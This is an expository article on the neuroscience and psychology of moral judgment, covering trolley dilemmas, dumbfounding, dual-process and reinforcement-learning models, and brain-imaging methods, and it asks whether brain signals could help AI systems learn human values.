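# The neuroscience of moral judgment and what brain signals could teach a value-learning system

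## Moral judgment, value learning and the ways of recording a brain

Moral judgment is the process by which a person comes to regard an act, rule or character as right or wrong. Psychologists study it by asking people to judge cases. Neuroscientists also record brain activity while people consider such cases, and examine how judgment changes after a brain injury.

The subject has practical relevance for engineers who want AI systems to act on human values. Writing those values out as a list of goals works badly, because a system can satisfy the wording of an instruction and miss its point. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, describe the aim as systems that "do what we mean, not what we say". One response is value learning, in which engineers build a system that infers what people value from data about them rather than giving it a fixed goal. What the system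 learns depends on those data. Ratings and choices capture only what people report or do, and some researchers hope that brain signals carry more. For morality, that hope depends on whether anyone can read moral approval or disgust reliably from one person's brain, and on whether the reading would match what that person believes is right.

### Ratings, choices and reactions

Suppose Lena asks a chatbot about a colleague who discovered that a mutual friend had padded her expenses. He reported the friend to the manager without talking to her first. The chatbot replies that he did the right thing, and Lena presses the thumbs-up button. The button press is explicit feedback because she produced it to evaluate the answer. But she also frowned as she read, slowed down at the word "right" and reread the sentence. These reactions are implicit feedback, which is information about a person's evaluation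 that comes from reactions the person did not produce in order to give feedback.

Chatbot developers already rely heavily on explicit feedback. *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* (Gherman and Zander, 2025) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Paid annotators score a chatbot's answers on a scale or pick the best from a list. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments, then use its predictions in place of the annotators' judgments as training continues. Gherman and Zander list several weaknesses of this procedure. Good annotation is expensive. Annotators rate only complete answers, so a rating doesn't show which word made an annotator frown. It also doesn't show the reason for the judgment, since a thumbs-up looks the same whether the annotator agreed with the moral claim or merely liked the tone.

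Even with better ratings, what people prefer would still differ from what they value. According to the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich (IEAI, 2026), developers of most widely used AI systems assume, openly or tacitly, that a system that follows human preferences will also follow human values. But Lena may prefer an answer that spares her an awkward conversation even if she thinks that answer is wrong.

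Implicit feedback can come from gaze, gesture, facial expression and heart rate as well as from the brain. Brain-based feedback uses a passive brain-computer interface, which detects mental states as they arise without requiring the user to control her brain activity deliberately. Zander and colleagues (2016) demonstrated a form of interaction "without any explicit input by the operator". In a Foresight Institute podcast, *Thorsten Zander on How we could teach AI empathy using brain signals*, Zander argues that continuous neural feedback could be much better than ratings for training AI, and distinguishes it from reading a person's thoughts.

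*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) proposes training AI models on brain data and puts the argument in simple notation. B(t) is a person's brain activity over time, A(t) is the person's observable actions, and B\*(t) is the data that an instrument records from the brain. Voluntary actions originate in the brain, so Donoso treats A(t) as a projection of B(t), meaning that words and ratings preserve some of the information in brain activity and lose the rest. If B\*(t) contains any information that A(t) lacks, a system that learns from both has more information than one that learns from A(t) alone.

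That seems right, but it shows only that more information is available. Whether the extra information concerns values is a separate empirical question, since B(t) also includes hunger, a stiff neck and the effort of reading small print. B\*(t) is also a crude approximation of B(t), and may well omit something Lena could have told a researcher in one sentence.

### Three things a signal might stand for

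Lena hears that a colleague reported a mutual friend to their manager for padding her expenses. She feels a flash of contempt for him, because friends do not inform on friends. This is her moral reaction, the immediate feeling or evaluation that a case provokes. At lunch somebody asks her whether he acted rightly, and she says yes, because padding expenses is theft. This is her moral verdict, the answer a person gives when asked whether an act is right or wrong. After thinking about it for a week, she concludes that he was wrong to report their friend without first giving her a chance to repay the money, but that reporting her would have been right if she had refused. This is her considered moral view, the view a person holds after reflection and is willing to stand by.

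A value learner that used Lena's contempt as its target would wrongly infer that she puts loyalty above honesty, and one that used her lunchtime answer would wrongly infer that she wants people to report every petty fraud at once. Her contempt and her considered view both count against the colleague, but only by coincidence. If the friend had refused to repay, Lena might have felt the same contempt and still thought the report justified.

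Timing is also a problem, because Lena had not yet formed her considered view on the day she heard the story. A recording from that day could contain, at most, traces of the dispositions that later led her to that view.

### The switch and the footbridge

Much of the research on moral judgment uses a few invented cases that began in philosophy. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one track to another, with five men working on one and a single man on the other. Foot compared him with a judge who can stop rioters from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man. In each case one person would die instead of five, yet most people accept steering toward the single man and recoil from framing the innocent one. Foot argued that this is because the duty not to injure people is stricter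 than the duty to help them. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does and should injure as few as he can, whereas the judge would injure one man to help others.

*The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) describes the two versions of the dilemma that researchers now use most. In the switch case, a trolley whose driver has fainted is heading for five workers. A bystander can throw a switch that turns the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one worker. In the footbridge case, the bystander stands on a bridge over the track beside a very large man, and can stop the trolley only by pushing him into its path. Thomson held that the bystander may throw the switch, and reported that everyone she asked thought it wrong to push the man.

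Psychologists call a case like this, where harming one person would save several others, a sacrificial dilemma. The sacrificial answer is that the harm is acceptable because it saves more people. Researchers often call this answer "utilitarian", after the theory that judges acts by the total welfare they produce, though a person can give it without holding the theory.

The same number of people die in both cases, so the difference must lie in how the one person dies. Thomson considered testing whether an agent uses someone as a means by asking if the five would still live if the one person vanished just before the agent acted. They would in the switch case, but not in the footbridge case, where the person's body is needed to stop the trolley. The footbridge case also requires the agent to push the victim. As an objection to the vanishing test, Thomson described a loop case, in which the side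 track curves back towards the five and only the single worker's body keeps the trolley from reaching them. The agent needs his body there, as on the footbridge, but pushes nobody. Thomson thought it was still permissible to turn the trolley, and concluded that the vanishing test was too simple.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, put all three cases to 70,000 visitors to a website. Averaged over countries, 81% accepted the sacrifice in the switch case, 72% in the loop case and 51% in the footbridge case. The order was the same in all 42 countries. The visitors were self-selected, and about a third were young, college-educated men, so the percentages are less reliable than the order. The footbridge figure is high compared with earlier results. *Virtual Morality* (2016) reports that most people usually approve of the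 sacrifice in the switch case and disapprove of it in the footbridge case. Awad and colleagues point to rising acceptance among younger people and the make-up of their sample as possible reasons for the difference.

Acceptance of the sacrifice also varied by country, and was lower where people have few chances to replace their friends and partners. Awad and colleagues suggest that accepting the sacrifice can make a person look untrustworthy, which hurts that person more in such places. They leave open whether this social pressure changes what people say or what they think, and survey answers cannot show which.

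A verdict also does not reveal the reaction behind it. Thomson observed that some people are uncomfortable with the idea of turning the trolley but still call it permissible. Dual-process theory, the best-known psychological account of these cases, attributes the conflicting answers to feeling and deliberate reasoning.

### What each method records

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks oxygen in the blood. *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations* (Koc, Rakowski and colleagues, 2026) explains how neural activity changes the signal. Active neurons use more oxygen, and within about two seconds the nearby vessels deliver far more than the neurons need. Blood flow rises by 30 to 50%, while oxygen use rises by only 10 to 15%. The extra blood flushes away haemoglobin that has already given up its oxygen. This haemoglobin disturbs the magnetic field and weakens the scanner's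 signal, so the signal rises as it clears, typically by less than 1%. The rise peaks four to six seconds after the neural activity and fades over 12 to 20 seconds. If Lena felt contempt and talked herself out of it two seconds later, the signals from the two episodes would merge into one slow rise and fall.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltage through electrodes on the scalp. It tracks the combined electrical activity of large groups of neurons from one millisecond to the next, which would be fast enough to tie a response to a single word. EEG is poor at locating that activity, because the skull and other tissue weaken and spread the voltages, and the electrodes sample only the surface of the volume that contains the sources. Many different arrangements of sources could produce the same pattern on the scalp, which is why the review *Simultaneous EEG-fMRI* (2022) describes finding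 the source as an ill-posed problem.

In functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), researchers shine light through the scalp and use the light that returns to estimate how much oxygen the blood in the outer brain is carrying. The signal reflects the same blood response as fMRI and has the same delay. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* (Jones, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2025) gives typical figures for fMRI and fNIRS, and the review *New Directions in Exercise Prescription* (2020) gives the spatial figure for EEG.

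| | fMRI | EEG | fNIRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time scale | Seconds | Milliseconds | Seconds |
| Spatial detail | About 3 mm | About 5 to 9 cm, or 3 cm after mathematical sharpening | About 25 to 30 mm |
| Reach | Whole brain | Mainly the cortex, the brain's outer layer | Outer 2 cm |
| Wearable | No | Yes | Yes |

People can't wear an fMRI scanner in daily life because they have to lie still inside a large, noisy magnet, and even tiny head movements corrupt the images. EEG and fNIRS equipment fits in a cap, and researchers have used fNIRS with people who were dancing, talking to each other or walking through London streets.

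Wearable sensors have their own sources of error. Movements of the eyes, face and neck produce voltages much larger than those from the brain. Hair and skin colour affect the accuracy of fNIRS, according to the editorial *Multimodal approaches to investigating neural dynamics in cognition and related clinical conditions* (2025). Codina, Blankertz and von Lühmann (2025), in *Multimodal fNIRS–EEG sensor fusion*, add that breathing, heart rate and blood pressure also alter the fNIRS signal. This complicates studies of moral reactions, because a person who is angry or disgusted may breathe differently. Codina and colleagues still regard newer, denser arrays of light sensors as a viable extension of fMRI to everyday settings.

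Smaller equipment also captures less information. In *Signal-specific performance of in-ear EEG*, Frei, Mainar and colleagues (2026) tested earbuds with a single recording channel against a 32-electrode cap in 19 adults. The earbuds detected the strong rhythm that appears when people close their eyes, but they did not reliably detect the brain's brief response to a tone, even with 200 repetitions to average. That response also became hard to detect in the cap data when the researchers used only two electrodes near the ears, so sensor placement probably explains part of the loss. A moral reaction to one sentence in a chat would occur only once, so there would be no repetitions to average.

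### Contrasts and brain regions

The whole brain is active all the time, so researchers learn very little from seeing that a region is active. Imaging studies compare conditions instead. In an example from Jones and colleagues, a person looks at faces in some blocks and houses in others, and the experimenter matches the pictures for brightness, contrast and variety. The analyst then fits the equation Y = Xβ + ε to the signal from each small cube of brain. Y is the recorded signal over time. X holds the timing of the faces and houses, adjusted for the delay of the blood response. β holds the best-fitting weight for each condition, and ε is the part of the signal that the model doesn't explain. The contrast between conditions is β(faces) − β(houses). If it is reliably above zero, that part of the brain responded more to faces.

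The interpretation of a result depends on the comparison condition. A researcher who contrasts stories about theft with stories about shopping varies the moral content, but the theft stories are probably also more unpleasant and more surprising, and any of these differences could produce the result. Rest is an even worse comparison, because people at rest tend to think about themselves and other people.

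A sound contrast shows that a region becomes more active during some mental process. That alone does not justify inferring the process from activity in the region, a step neuroscientists call reverse inference. For example, suppose that a region responds in 80% of the moments when a person feels disgust and in 40% of all other moments, and that the person feels disgust 10% of the time. In 100 moments, the region responds 8 times with disgust and 36 times without it, so when it responds, the chance that the person feels disgust is 8 in 44, or about 18%.

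Four regions recur in research on moral judgment. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) lies low behind the forehead, near the midline, and researchers link it to feeling and to the overall value of options. As Donoso recounts, it tracks the value of quite different goods on what looks like a common scale. A value learner could use such a scale, but a high reading would not by itself distinguish moral approval from the expectation of food. Researchers link the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (dlPFC), higher up and towards the side, to working memory and deliberate control. The temporoparietal junction (TPJ), above and behind the ear, contributes to reasoning about other people's beliefs and intentions, which people need to distinguish accidental from attempted harm. The anterior insula, in a fold beneath the brain's outer surface, becomes active in disgust, but also in pain, in response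 to unfairness and in many other arousing states.

The dlPFC and the TPJ lie close enough to the scalp for fNIRS to reach. The anterior insula and much of the vmPFC lie deeper, so a wearable optical device would be worst at measuring the regions most closely linked to feeling and value.

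## Theories of how feeling and reasoning produce a moral verdict

Psychologists disagree about what feeling contributes to a moral verdict. In some theories, a flash of contempt like Lena's normally settles the verdict, while in others it is one consideration among several. Which theory is right therefore affects both what a brain recording means and how much a value learner would lose by missing the regions linked to feeling.

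### Intuition first, reasons afterwards

*The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) opens with a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who decide to have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy the experience, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately say that the siblings did wrong, and only then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding, then remember the contraception, or they mention emotional damage, which the story rules out. Many end up saying that they know it is wrong but can't explain why. *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000) reported this state, in which people keep a moral judgment after running out of reasons for it.

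In Haidt's social intuitionist model, intuition usually causes a moral judgment, and reasoning comes later, when somebody asks for a justification. A moral intuition is a judgment that appears suddenly in consciousness, with a feeling of good or bad, while the person is unaware of any steps that led to it. Moral reasoning is conscious, effortful and proceeds in steps. The reasoner looks for arguments to support the judgment already made, like a lawyer defending a client. Arguments can still change minds, but mostly other people's, by triggering new intuitions. A friend's disapproval can also shift a person's judgment without any argument.

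Haidt allows that people sometimes reason their way past a weak intuition, or form a competing intuition by imagining someone else's position, but he thinks they rarely do either on their own. To test whether feeling can drive judgment, Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust on reading an ordinary word, either "take" or "often". The participants then judged the behaviour in short stories more harshly when the story contained their word. This is good evidence that an added feeling can alter a verdict, but it doesn't show that feelings produce most verdicts.

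Haidt's account of the brain draws on Antonio Damasio's proposal that the vmPFC combines learned bodily feelings with a person's knowledge and plans. Haidt also cites evidence that people begin to evaluate what they see within a quarter of a second. If Haidt is right, an early signal of approval or disapproval should predict the verdict, and much of the later activity in brain regions involved in reasoning would come from the search for a justification.

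That would suit a value learner, because the reaction would nearly match the verdict. But when someone does overrule a strong intuition by reasoning, Haidt expects the intuition to persist under the surface. Lena's contempt could still be there at lunch, after she had overruled it.

### The dispute over dumbfounding

In the original dumbfounding study, an experimenter interviewed 31 American students. At first 20% accepted what Julie and Mark did, and this rose to 32% after the experimenter rebutted the others' objections. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the remaining 68% still had reasons but had stopped voicing them.

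The researchers first asked 24 students how believable the story was, on a scale from 0 to 100. The claim that the siblings' relationship would not suffer averaged 25, and the claim that there would be no bad consequences averaged 20. They then interviewed 28 other students, of whom 21 disapproved. None of those who heard the counterarguments changed their minds, and 15 of the 21 chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. By Haidt's criteria they looked dumbfounded. Yet none of the 21 accepted that the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most said that they had felt under pressure or had assumed they were supposed to answer as if no harm could occur.

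In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for students who had no reason to object. Of 53 students, 14 believed that the act was harmless and that breaking a moral norm is acceptable when nobody gets hurt. Four of these 14 had still disapproved of the act. After an interview, only one kept his disapproval without resolving the contradiction. That is 1 in 14 of the students without a reason to object, which is a very small sample. The rate among all the students, 1 in 53, underestimates how often people without reasons become dumbfounded, because 39 of the 53 did not qualify.

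Other researchers have found more moral dumbfounding. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, measured rates between 16% and 32% in two samples, depending on whether they counted bare assertions such as "it's just wrong". McHugh (2023) also found dumbfounding in Chinese and Indian samples and in one drawn mainly from North Africa and the Middle East. Dumbfounding is probably real but much less common than the first study suggested.

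How often students expected harm does not show whether that expectation caused their disapproval. Royzman and colleagues accept that some students may have expected harm because they already thought the act wrong. Which came first matters for value learning. If expected harm produces the disapproval, the disapproval is evidence that the person cares about the siblings' welfare, and it should weaken if she comes to believe the siblings will be fine. If the disapproval comes first, her stated concern for their welfare may have little to do with it.

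### Two processes in competition

Joshua Greene's dual-process theory gives reasoning a larger role. Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, attribute moral judgment to both intuitive and rational processes. In the switch case, controlled reasoning favours saving five people, and little opposes it. In the footbridge case, the same reasoning favours pushing the man, but an automatic emotional response to harming someone at close quarters opposes it. This explains why people judge the two cases differently and why the footbridge case feels like a harder choice.

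Dual-process theory predicts stronger emotional responses to the footbridge dilemma than to the switch dilemma, and more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (dlPFC) when people approve of sacrificing one person to save several. Greene reported both patterns in his imaging experiments. On this theory, an emotional signal would be one input to the verdict, so a strong response would show that the person felt an objection to pushing, but not whether they judged pushing to be wrong.

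In *Action, Outcome, and Value*, Cushman (2013) argues that the contrast between emotion and reasoning is too crude. Calculating that five is more than one does not motivate a person who doesn't care about the five, so the decision to sacrifice one person to save five requires feeling too. The aversion to pushing also requires a good deal of information processing. People object more when the agent uses bodily force, and more when the victim's death is the means of saving the others than when it is a side effect. The feeling can respond to these differences only if some process has already analysed who does what to whom, and why.

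This objection makes brain signals harder to interpret. If both processes involve feeling, activity in a region linked to feeling could accompany either answer, since it might come from concern for the five workers or from horror at pushing the man.

### Values of acts and values of outcomes

Cushman's alternative keeps two processes but distinguishes them by what they assign value to. The distinction comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how people, animals and machines use reward and punishment to learn which actions to take. A model-based learner builds a map of which actions lead to which outcomes and searches it for the best result. This is flexible but takes a lot of computation.

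A model-free learner has no such map and instead stores one number for each action in each situation, a running estimate of how well that action has turned out. In Cushman's example, the stored value is 1.3 and the action brings a reward of 2.0, so the learner raises the value part of the way towards the reward, to 1.5. Actions that lead to valuable actions also gain value, so a sequence can become attractive even though the learner has no record of where it leads.

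Experiments with rats show the difference. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then feeds it until it is full and returns it to the lever. Under some conditions the rat keeps pressing, because it still values pressing even though it no longer wants the food. Under other conditions it presses less, as if it knows that the lever is for getting food, so rats seem to have both systems.

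Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, makes a similar proposal and describes how such models add the values from different systems together. With two systems, a simple version of the sum is:

V(a) = w·Q_MB(a) + (1 − w)·Q_MF(a)

V(a) is the overall value of action a. Q_MB(a) is its model-based value, which comes from the outcomes the person foresees. Q_MF(a) is its model-free value, stored from past experience of acts of that kind. The weight w runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much the foreseen outcomes count.

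To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose each life counts for 1 and doing nothing has a value of 0. Acting saves five people and kills one, so Q_MB is 5 − 1 = 4 in both the switch and the footbridge case. Throwing a switch has no particular history of bad results, so let its Q_MF be 0. Pushing people has usually led to tears and punishment, so let its Q_MF be −6.

| | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 |
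|---|---|---|
| Throw the switch | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 | 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.8 |
| Push the man | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−6) = −1 | 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × (−6) = 1 |

Pushing the man has a value of 10w − 6, where w is the weight a person gives to foreseen outcomes, so the verdict changes at w = 0.6. A person with a weight of 0.5 refuses to push and one with a weight of 0.7 accepts pushing, even though they agree on the facts and are equally averse to pushing. Both would throw the switch. Crockett's version turns values into probabilities instead of fixed choices. In the simplest form, the probability of choosing to push is 1/(1 + e^(−V)), where V is the value of pushing. This is 27% for the first person (V = −1) and 73% for the second (V = 1).

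The sum also shows how a brain signal could add information to an answer. A person with w = 0.75 and an extreme aversion of −16 arrives at 3 − 4 = −1, the same overall value as the person with w = 0.5 and an aversion of −6. Their verdicts would not distinguish them, but a reliable measure of Q_MF could. However, nobody could work out the verdict from Q_MF without also knowing w.

Cushman's best evidence that people value acts separately from their outcomes comes from studies of pretend violence. In one experiment, participants performed harmless actions that looked violent, such as firing a fake gun at the experimenter or hitting a plastic doll against a table. Their blood vessels constricted, a bodily sign of aversion. The response was weaker when they watched someone else do the same, so the thought of injury alone is unlikely to explain it. In related surveys, people who said they would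 be upset to stab a fellow actor with a stage knife were more likely to reject the sacrifice in moral dilemmas, even when the two tasks were two years apart. Distress at seeing someone get hurt predicted these answers weakly or not at all.

This complicates value learning. An actor who recoils from a stage stabbing does not think the scene is wrong. A system that interpreted the recoil as disapproval would learn a false value, even if it measured the recoil accurately.

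Some cases are difficult for the theory because people judge them differently even though the act and the outcome are the same. Crockett discusses a version of the footbridge case in which the agent throws a switch that drops the man through a trapdoor, so that his body stops the trolley. People judge this more harshly than throwing a switch that diverts the trolley onto a track where a man happens to be standing. McHugh, Francis and colleagues (2024) argue in *To beckon or not to beckon* that a theory of acts and outcomes cannot adequately explain the difference.

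Cushman explains the difference between the trapdoor and diversion cases by treating the choice of an intermediate goal as an internal act with its own history of outcomes. The trapdoor plan includes the goal "harm a person", which has usually ended badly, while the diversion plan includes only "divert a trolley". Crockett adds a Pavlovian system, meaning fixed, reflex-like tendencies to approach good things and withdraw from bad ones. This system can stop a person's mental search through an action's consequences when that search reaches something horrible. If the search stops at the man's death in the diversion case, the five rescued workers still count, because their rescue lies on another branch. In the trapdoor case their rescue depends on the death, so it isn't counted either. With complete pruning, which leaves out the death and everything that depends on it, diverting the trolley would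 be worth 5 and opening the trapdoor 0.

Either explanation could be right, but both make the signal harder to interpret. In Cushman's explanation, a stored aversion can respond to the structure of a plan as well as to a familiar movement like a push. In Crockett's, a person may appear to ignore five lives because she never got as far as considering them.

Researchers most often link model-free learning to dopamine neurons in the midbrain and to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. They link model-based learning to the lateral prefrontal cortex. A signal from the basal ganglia might therefore reflect a stored aversion, which is one input to the verdict. But Cushman adds that the basal ganglia also seem to help select which thoughts and rules enter working memory, so they may also be active when someone reasons carefully.

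### One overall value

Some critics of dual-process theory, including Jorge Moll and colleagues, argue that feeling and thinking must ultimately combine, and that dividing them into opposing systems is misleading. On an integration account, the brain weighs feelings and consequences together to give each option one overall value. Cushman replies that systems can interact and still be distinct. He notes that American politics has factions and compromises, but nobody could understand it without distinguishing Republicans from Democrats.

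The two views are largely compatible. Crockett's model has separate systems whose outputs meet in the medial prefrontal cortex, which includes the vmPFC. In the equation, this region would carry something close to V(a), which integration theorists would regard as the most important quantity. A signal for V would be closer to the verdict than any signal for the separate inputs, so on this account it is the best target for a value learner.

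It would still differ from the verdict, because V ranks the options by how attractive they are overall, while a verdict classifies an act as permissible or not. The people Thomson described, who disliked the idea of turning the trolley but thought it permissible, might assign that act a low value. Like the vmPFC's common scale, V may also mix moral approval with other attractions, and Greene and Young (2020) conclude that none of the neural systems that shape moral thinking has so far turned out to be specifically moral.

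### What the agent meant

Liane Young and Rebecca Saxe put judgments about other people's minds at the centre of moral judgment. Suppose a woman puts white powder in a friend's coffee. If she thinks it is sugar but it is poison and the friend dies, most people see a tragic accident. If she thinks it is poison but it is sugar and the friend is fine, they see attempted murder. They judge the harmless act more harshly because of what she believed.

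Cushman (2015) warns against describing such experiments as a contest between intent and outcome. Someone does a thing intentionally when she forms a plan, acts on it, and brings about the result through that action. People seldom judge an intention that never led to an act, or an outcome that nobody caused. Hauser (2007) found that people's judgments of moral dilemmas followed a consistent pattern, but that most people could not give reasons that accounted for their own judgments. This suggests that people may work out an agent's plans and their effects without being aware of it.

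An intention-centred account therefore gives the TPJ a central role. Activity there would be an input to the verdict but would not indicate approval or disapproval, so the TPJ could respond just as strongly when a person concludes that the agent was innocent as when she concludes he was guilty. Greene and Young propose that systems representing mental states inform and adjust the values of acts and outcomes. In the notation above, Q_MB and Q_MF would both depend on what the judge thinks the agent was trying to do.

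How much intention matters may depend on the kind of offence. Young and Saxe reported in 2011 that innocent intentions excused accidental harm more than accidental violations of purity, such as incest between people who did not know they were related. Kupfer and colleagues later found no statistically significant difference between the two domains. *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026) shows that the difference in their data is significant under a model better suited to rating scales. This finding is consistent with several separate moral systems, but also with a single system that weighs intention differently for different offences. Either way, a value learner could not apply one fixed rule about intention to both injuries and taboos.

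### Whether a feeling can be intelligent

The philosopher Peter Railton disputes the idea, suggested by the rat at the lever, that intuitive feelings are an unthinking leftover from earlier rewards. He argues that people acquire moral understanding through the general learning abilities they use everywhere else, and that these abilities build rich models of situations, including who is involved and what kind of person would act in a given way. An immediate feeling can draw on such a model even when the person cannot explain the feeling. An experienced nurse's unease about a patient might be a similar case outside morality.

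McHugh and colleagues describe new trolley cases that Railton used to test the idea on his ethics students. In one, a bystander waves to five workers so that they step clear, but another man sees the wave, steps onto the track and dies. In another, the bystander beckons a large man onto the track, and his body stops the trolley. Neither case involves force, yet 87% of the students would wave and only 42% would beckon. In a third case, a passenger can save a bus by pushing a large man onto a suicide bomber, which kills both. Although this case involves a push, the students' answers were closer to their answers for the switch than for the footbridge. Almost half said they would trust a roommate more if the roommate had done this. Railton took these results to show that people respond to what an act reveals about the agent.

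McHugh and colleagues noticed that the man who sees the wave dies as a side effect, while the man who is beckoned dies as the means of stopping the trolley. They wrote new versions that paired each gesture with each kind of death, and gave all four to 305 students. Whether the death was a means or a side effect made a large difference to the answers, but the gesture made none. This removes Railton's evidence that beckoning in itself seems like a special betrayal. It doesn't undermine his broader claim, because a feeling that distinguishes means from side effects is already responding to something fairly subtle. The bus case also supports that claim, though his class samples had at most 45 students.

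Crockett's model is also partly compatible with this view. When people imagine a situation, the imagined results can retrain their stored values, so an aversion can come to reflect things they have thought through. If Railton is right, a moral reaction is still one input to the verdict, but it is unusually informative because it might contain considerations that the person has never put into words and that no rating would capture.

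### Where the predictions differ

Haidt and Greene expect different results when a distracting task interferes with reasoning. Haidt predicted in 2001 that people would give worse reasons but the same initial judgments. *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (2023) reports an experiment with 1,686 participants that matched this prediction. Distraction reduced reason-giving and increased dumbfounding but did not change judgments. Greene's theory predicts that effortful thinking favours the answer with the better consequences, so distraction should make people less likely to endorse sacrificing one person to save five, as Rehren explains in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (2024). The dumbfounding result does not refute this, because the story of Julie and Mark involves no lives to save that effortful thinking could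 weigh against the first reaction.

The theories also differ on when brain activity should predict the verdict. If Haidt is right, activity in the first moments should usually predict it, and later activity should add little. If Greene is right, predictions from early activity in the footbridge case will often be wrong for people who go on to accept the sacrifice, and later activity in control regions should correct them.

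The vmPFC might supply a feeling or represent an overall value. If it supplies the aversion to pushing, it should respond most when that aversion is strong, and damage to it should make people more willing to push. If it represents overall value, its response should follow whichever option the person favours, and damage might make answers less consistent without shifting them in one direction. Crockett expects the region to combine values and also expects damage to increase sacrificial answers. Both can be true only if foreseen outcomes can still influence the verdict through another route after the damage.

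Railton and Cushman disagree most clearly about what happens when someone learns a new fact. Suppose a participant discovers that the man on the footbridge is a dummy. On Cushman's account, her aversion comes from a stored value for pushing people, so it should persist for a while, as the rat's lever-pressing did. On Railton's account, it comes from a model of the situation, so it should fall as soon as she understands. The fake-gun experiment partly supports Cushman, since participants reacted even though they knew the gun could not fire. But the experiment did not include a real gun for comparison, so it cannot show how much that knowledge had already reduced their reaction.

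## Brain imaging during sacrificial dilemmas

In 2001, Greene and his colleagues tested dual-process theory's prediction that cases like the footbridge provoke a stronger emotional response. In 2004, they tested the theory's other imaging prediction, that the dlPFC is linked to sacrificial answers. Much of the later imaging research on sacrificial dilemmas builds on these two studies or disputes them.

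### Personal and impersonal harm

The fMRI signal is too noisy for a comparison of just two cases, so Greene, Sommerville and colleagues (2001) used about 60 cases in three sets in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*. They counted a moral case as personal if the action was likely to cause serious bodily harm, the harm would fall on a particular person or group, and the harm did not come from deflecting an existing threat onto somebody else. The last condition is meant to distinguish creating a harm, as when someone pushes a man in front of a trolley, from redirecting a harm that is already on its way, as when someone diverts the trolley.

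The personal set included the footbridge case, taking one person's organs to give to five others, and throwing people off a sinking lifeboat. The impersonal set contained all the other moral cases, such as steering the trolley, keeping the money from a lost wallet, or voting for a policy that would cause more deaths than its alternatives. The non-moral cases involved choices such as whether to travel by bus or train.

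Nine undergraduates took part in the first experiment and nine others in the second. They read each case in the scanner and pressed a button to call the proposed action "appropriate" or "inappropriate". For each case, the researchers averaged eight images taken over 16 seconds around the button press. This average combined any horror, any second thoughts and the final decision, so the researchers could not test Haidt's expectation that the first moments predict the verdict.

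In both experiments, three areas were more active for the personal cases than for the impersonal moral or non-moral ones: the medial frontal gyrus, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes; the posterior cingulate, on the midline further back; and the angular gyrus, towards the back of the brain on each side. Earlier studies had linked all three to emotion. Parietal areas linked to working memory were less active for the personal cases. In most of these areas, activity was similar for the impersonal moral and non-moral cases. Magnetic distortion kept the researchers from imaging the orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobes, so the experiments missed part of the region around the vmPFC.

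Greene and colleagues tested whether the personal dilemmas had activated the three areas simply because they contained more upsetting words. Five people named the colours of emotional and neutral words, some of which came from the dilemmas. The emotional words produced no significant extra activity in the three areas, while the personal dilemmas again activated the medial frontal gyrus. Upsetting vocabulary is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the result also makes it less certain that these areas should be called "emotional". A null result from five people is weak evidence for both conclusions.

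Greene, Nystrom and colleagues (2004), in *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment*, scanned 32 more people and pooled their data with those from the second experiment. This time they also compared cases within the personal set. Difficult cases, which they identified by slow answers, produced more activity in the dlPFC and in the anterior cingulate, a midline region that many researchers link to detecting conflict. Among these difficult cases, the dlPFC was more active when people gave the sacrificial answer. This is better evidence for dual-process theory than the 2001 contrast, because it compares answers to the same kind of case.

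Berker (2009) points out in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* that posterior cingulate activity also went with the sacrificial answer. This complicates the simplest form of Greene's theory, which ties emotion to refusal, because Greene had counted the posterior cingulate among the emotional regions. Greene has suggested that the feelings behind refusals work like an alarm, while those behind sacrificial answers work like a currency, which people can weigh. Berker objects that Greene's only support for this distinction is his own experience of thinking about the cases. A value learner that treated posterior cingulate activity as moral aversion would make its worst errors with people who accept the harm.

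### The delay that disappeared

The 2001 paper also reported that participants took an average of 6.8 seconds to answer "appropriate" in the personal cases and 5.0 seconds to answer "inappropriate". The other two sets showed no such difference. Greene and colleagues compared this to the Stroop task, in which people are slow to name the ink colour of the word "red" when the ink is green, because they read the word automatically. On their interpretation, people who approved of pushing the man had to overcome an automatic objection before answering.

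McGuire, Langdon and colleagues (2009) found in *A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research* that a small number of cases had produced the whole effect. In one, a young architect considers pushing a hateful boss off a building to be rid of him, and almost everyone quickly says no.

Such a case distorts the averages. Suppose ten people judge the architect case and all say no after 3 seconds. They also judge a hard case, in which five say yes and five say no, all after 7 seconds. The average yes takes 7 seconds, and the average no takes (10 × 3 + 5 × 7)/15, or about 4.3 seconds. Yes looks much slower than no, even though both answers took 7 seconds in the only case where anyone said yes.

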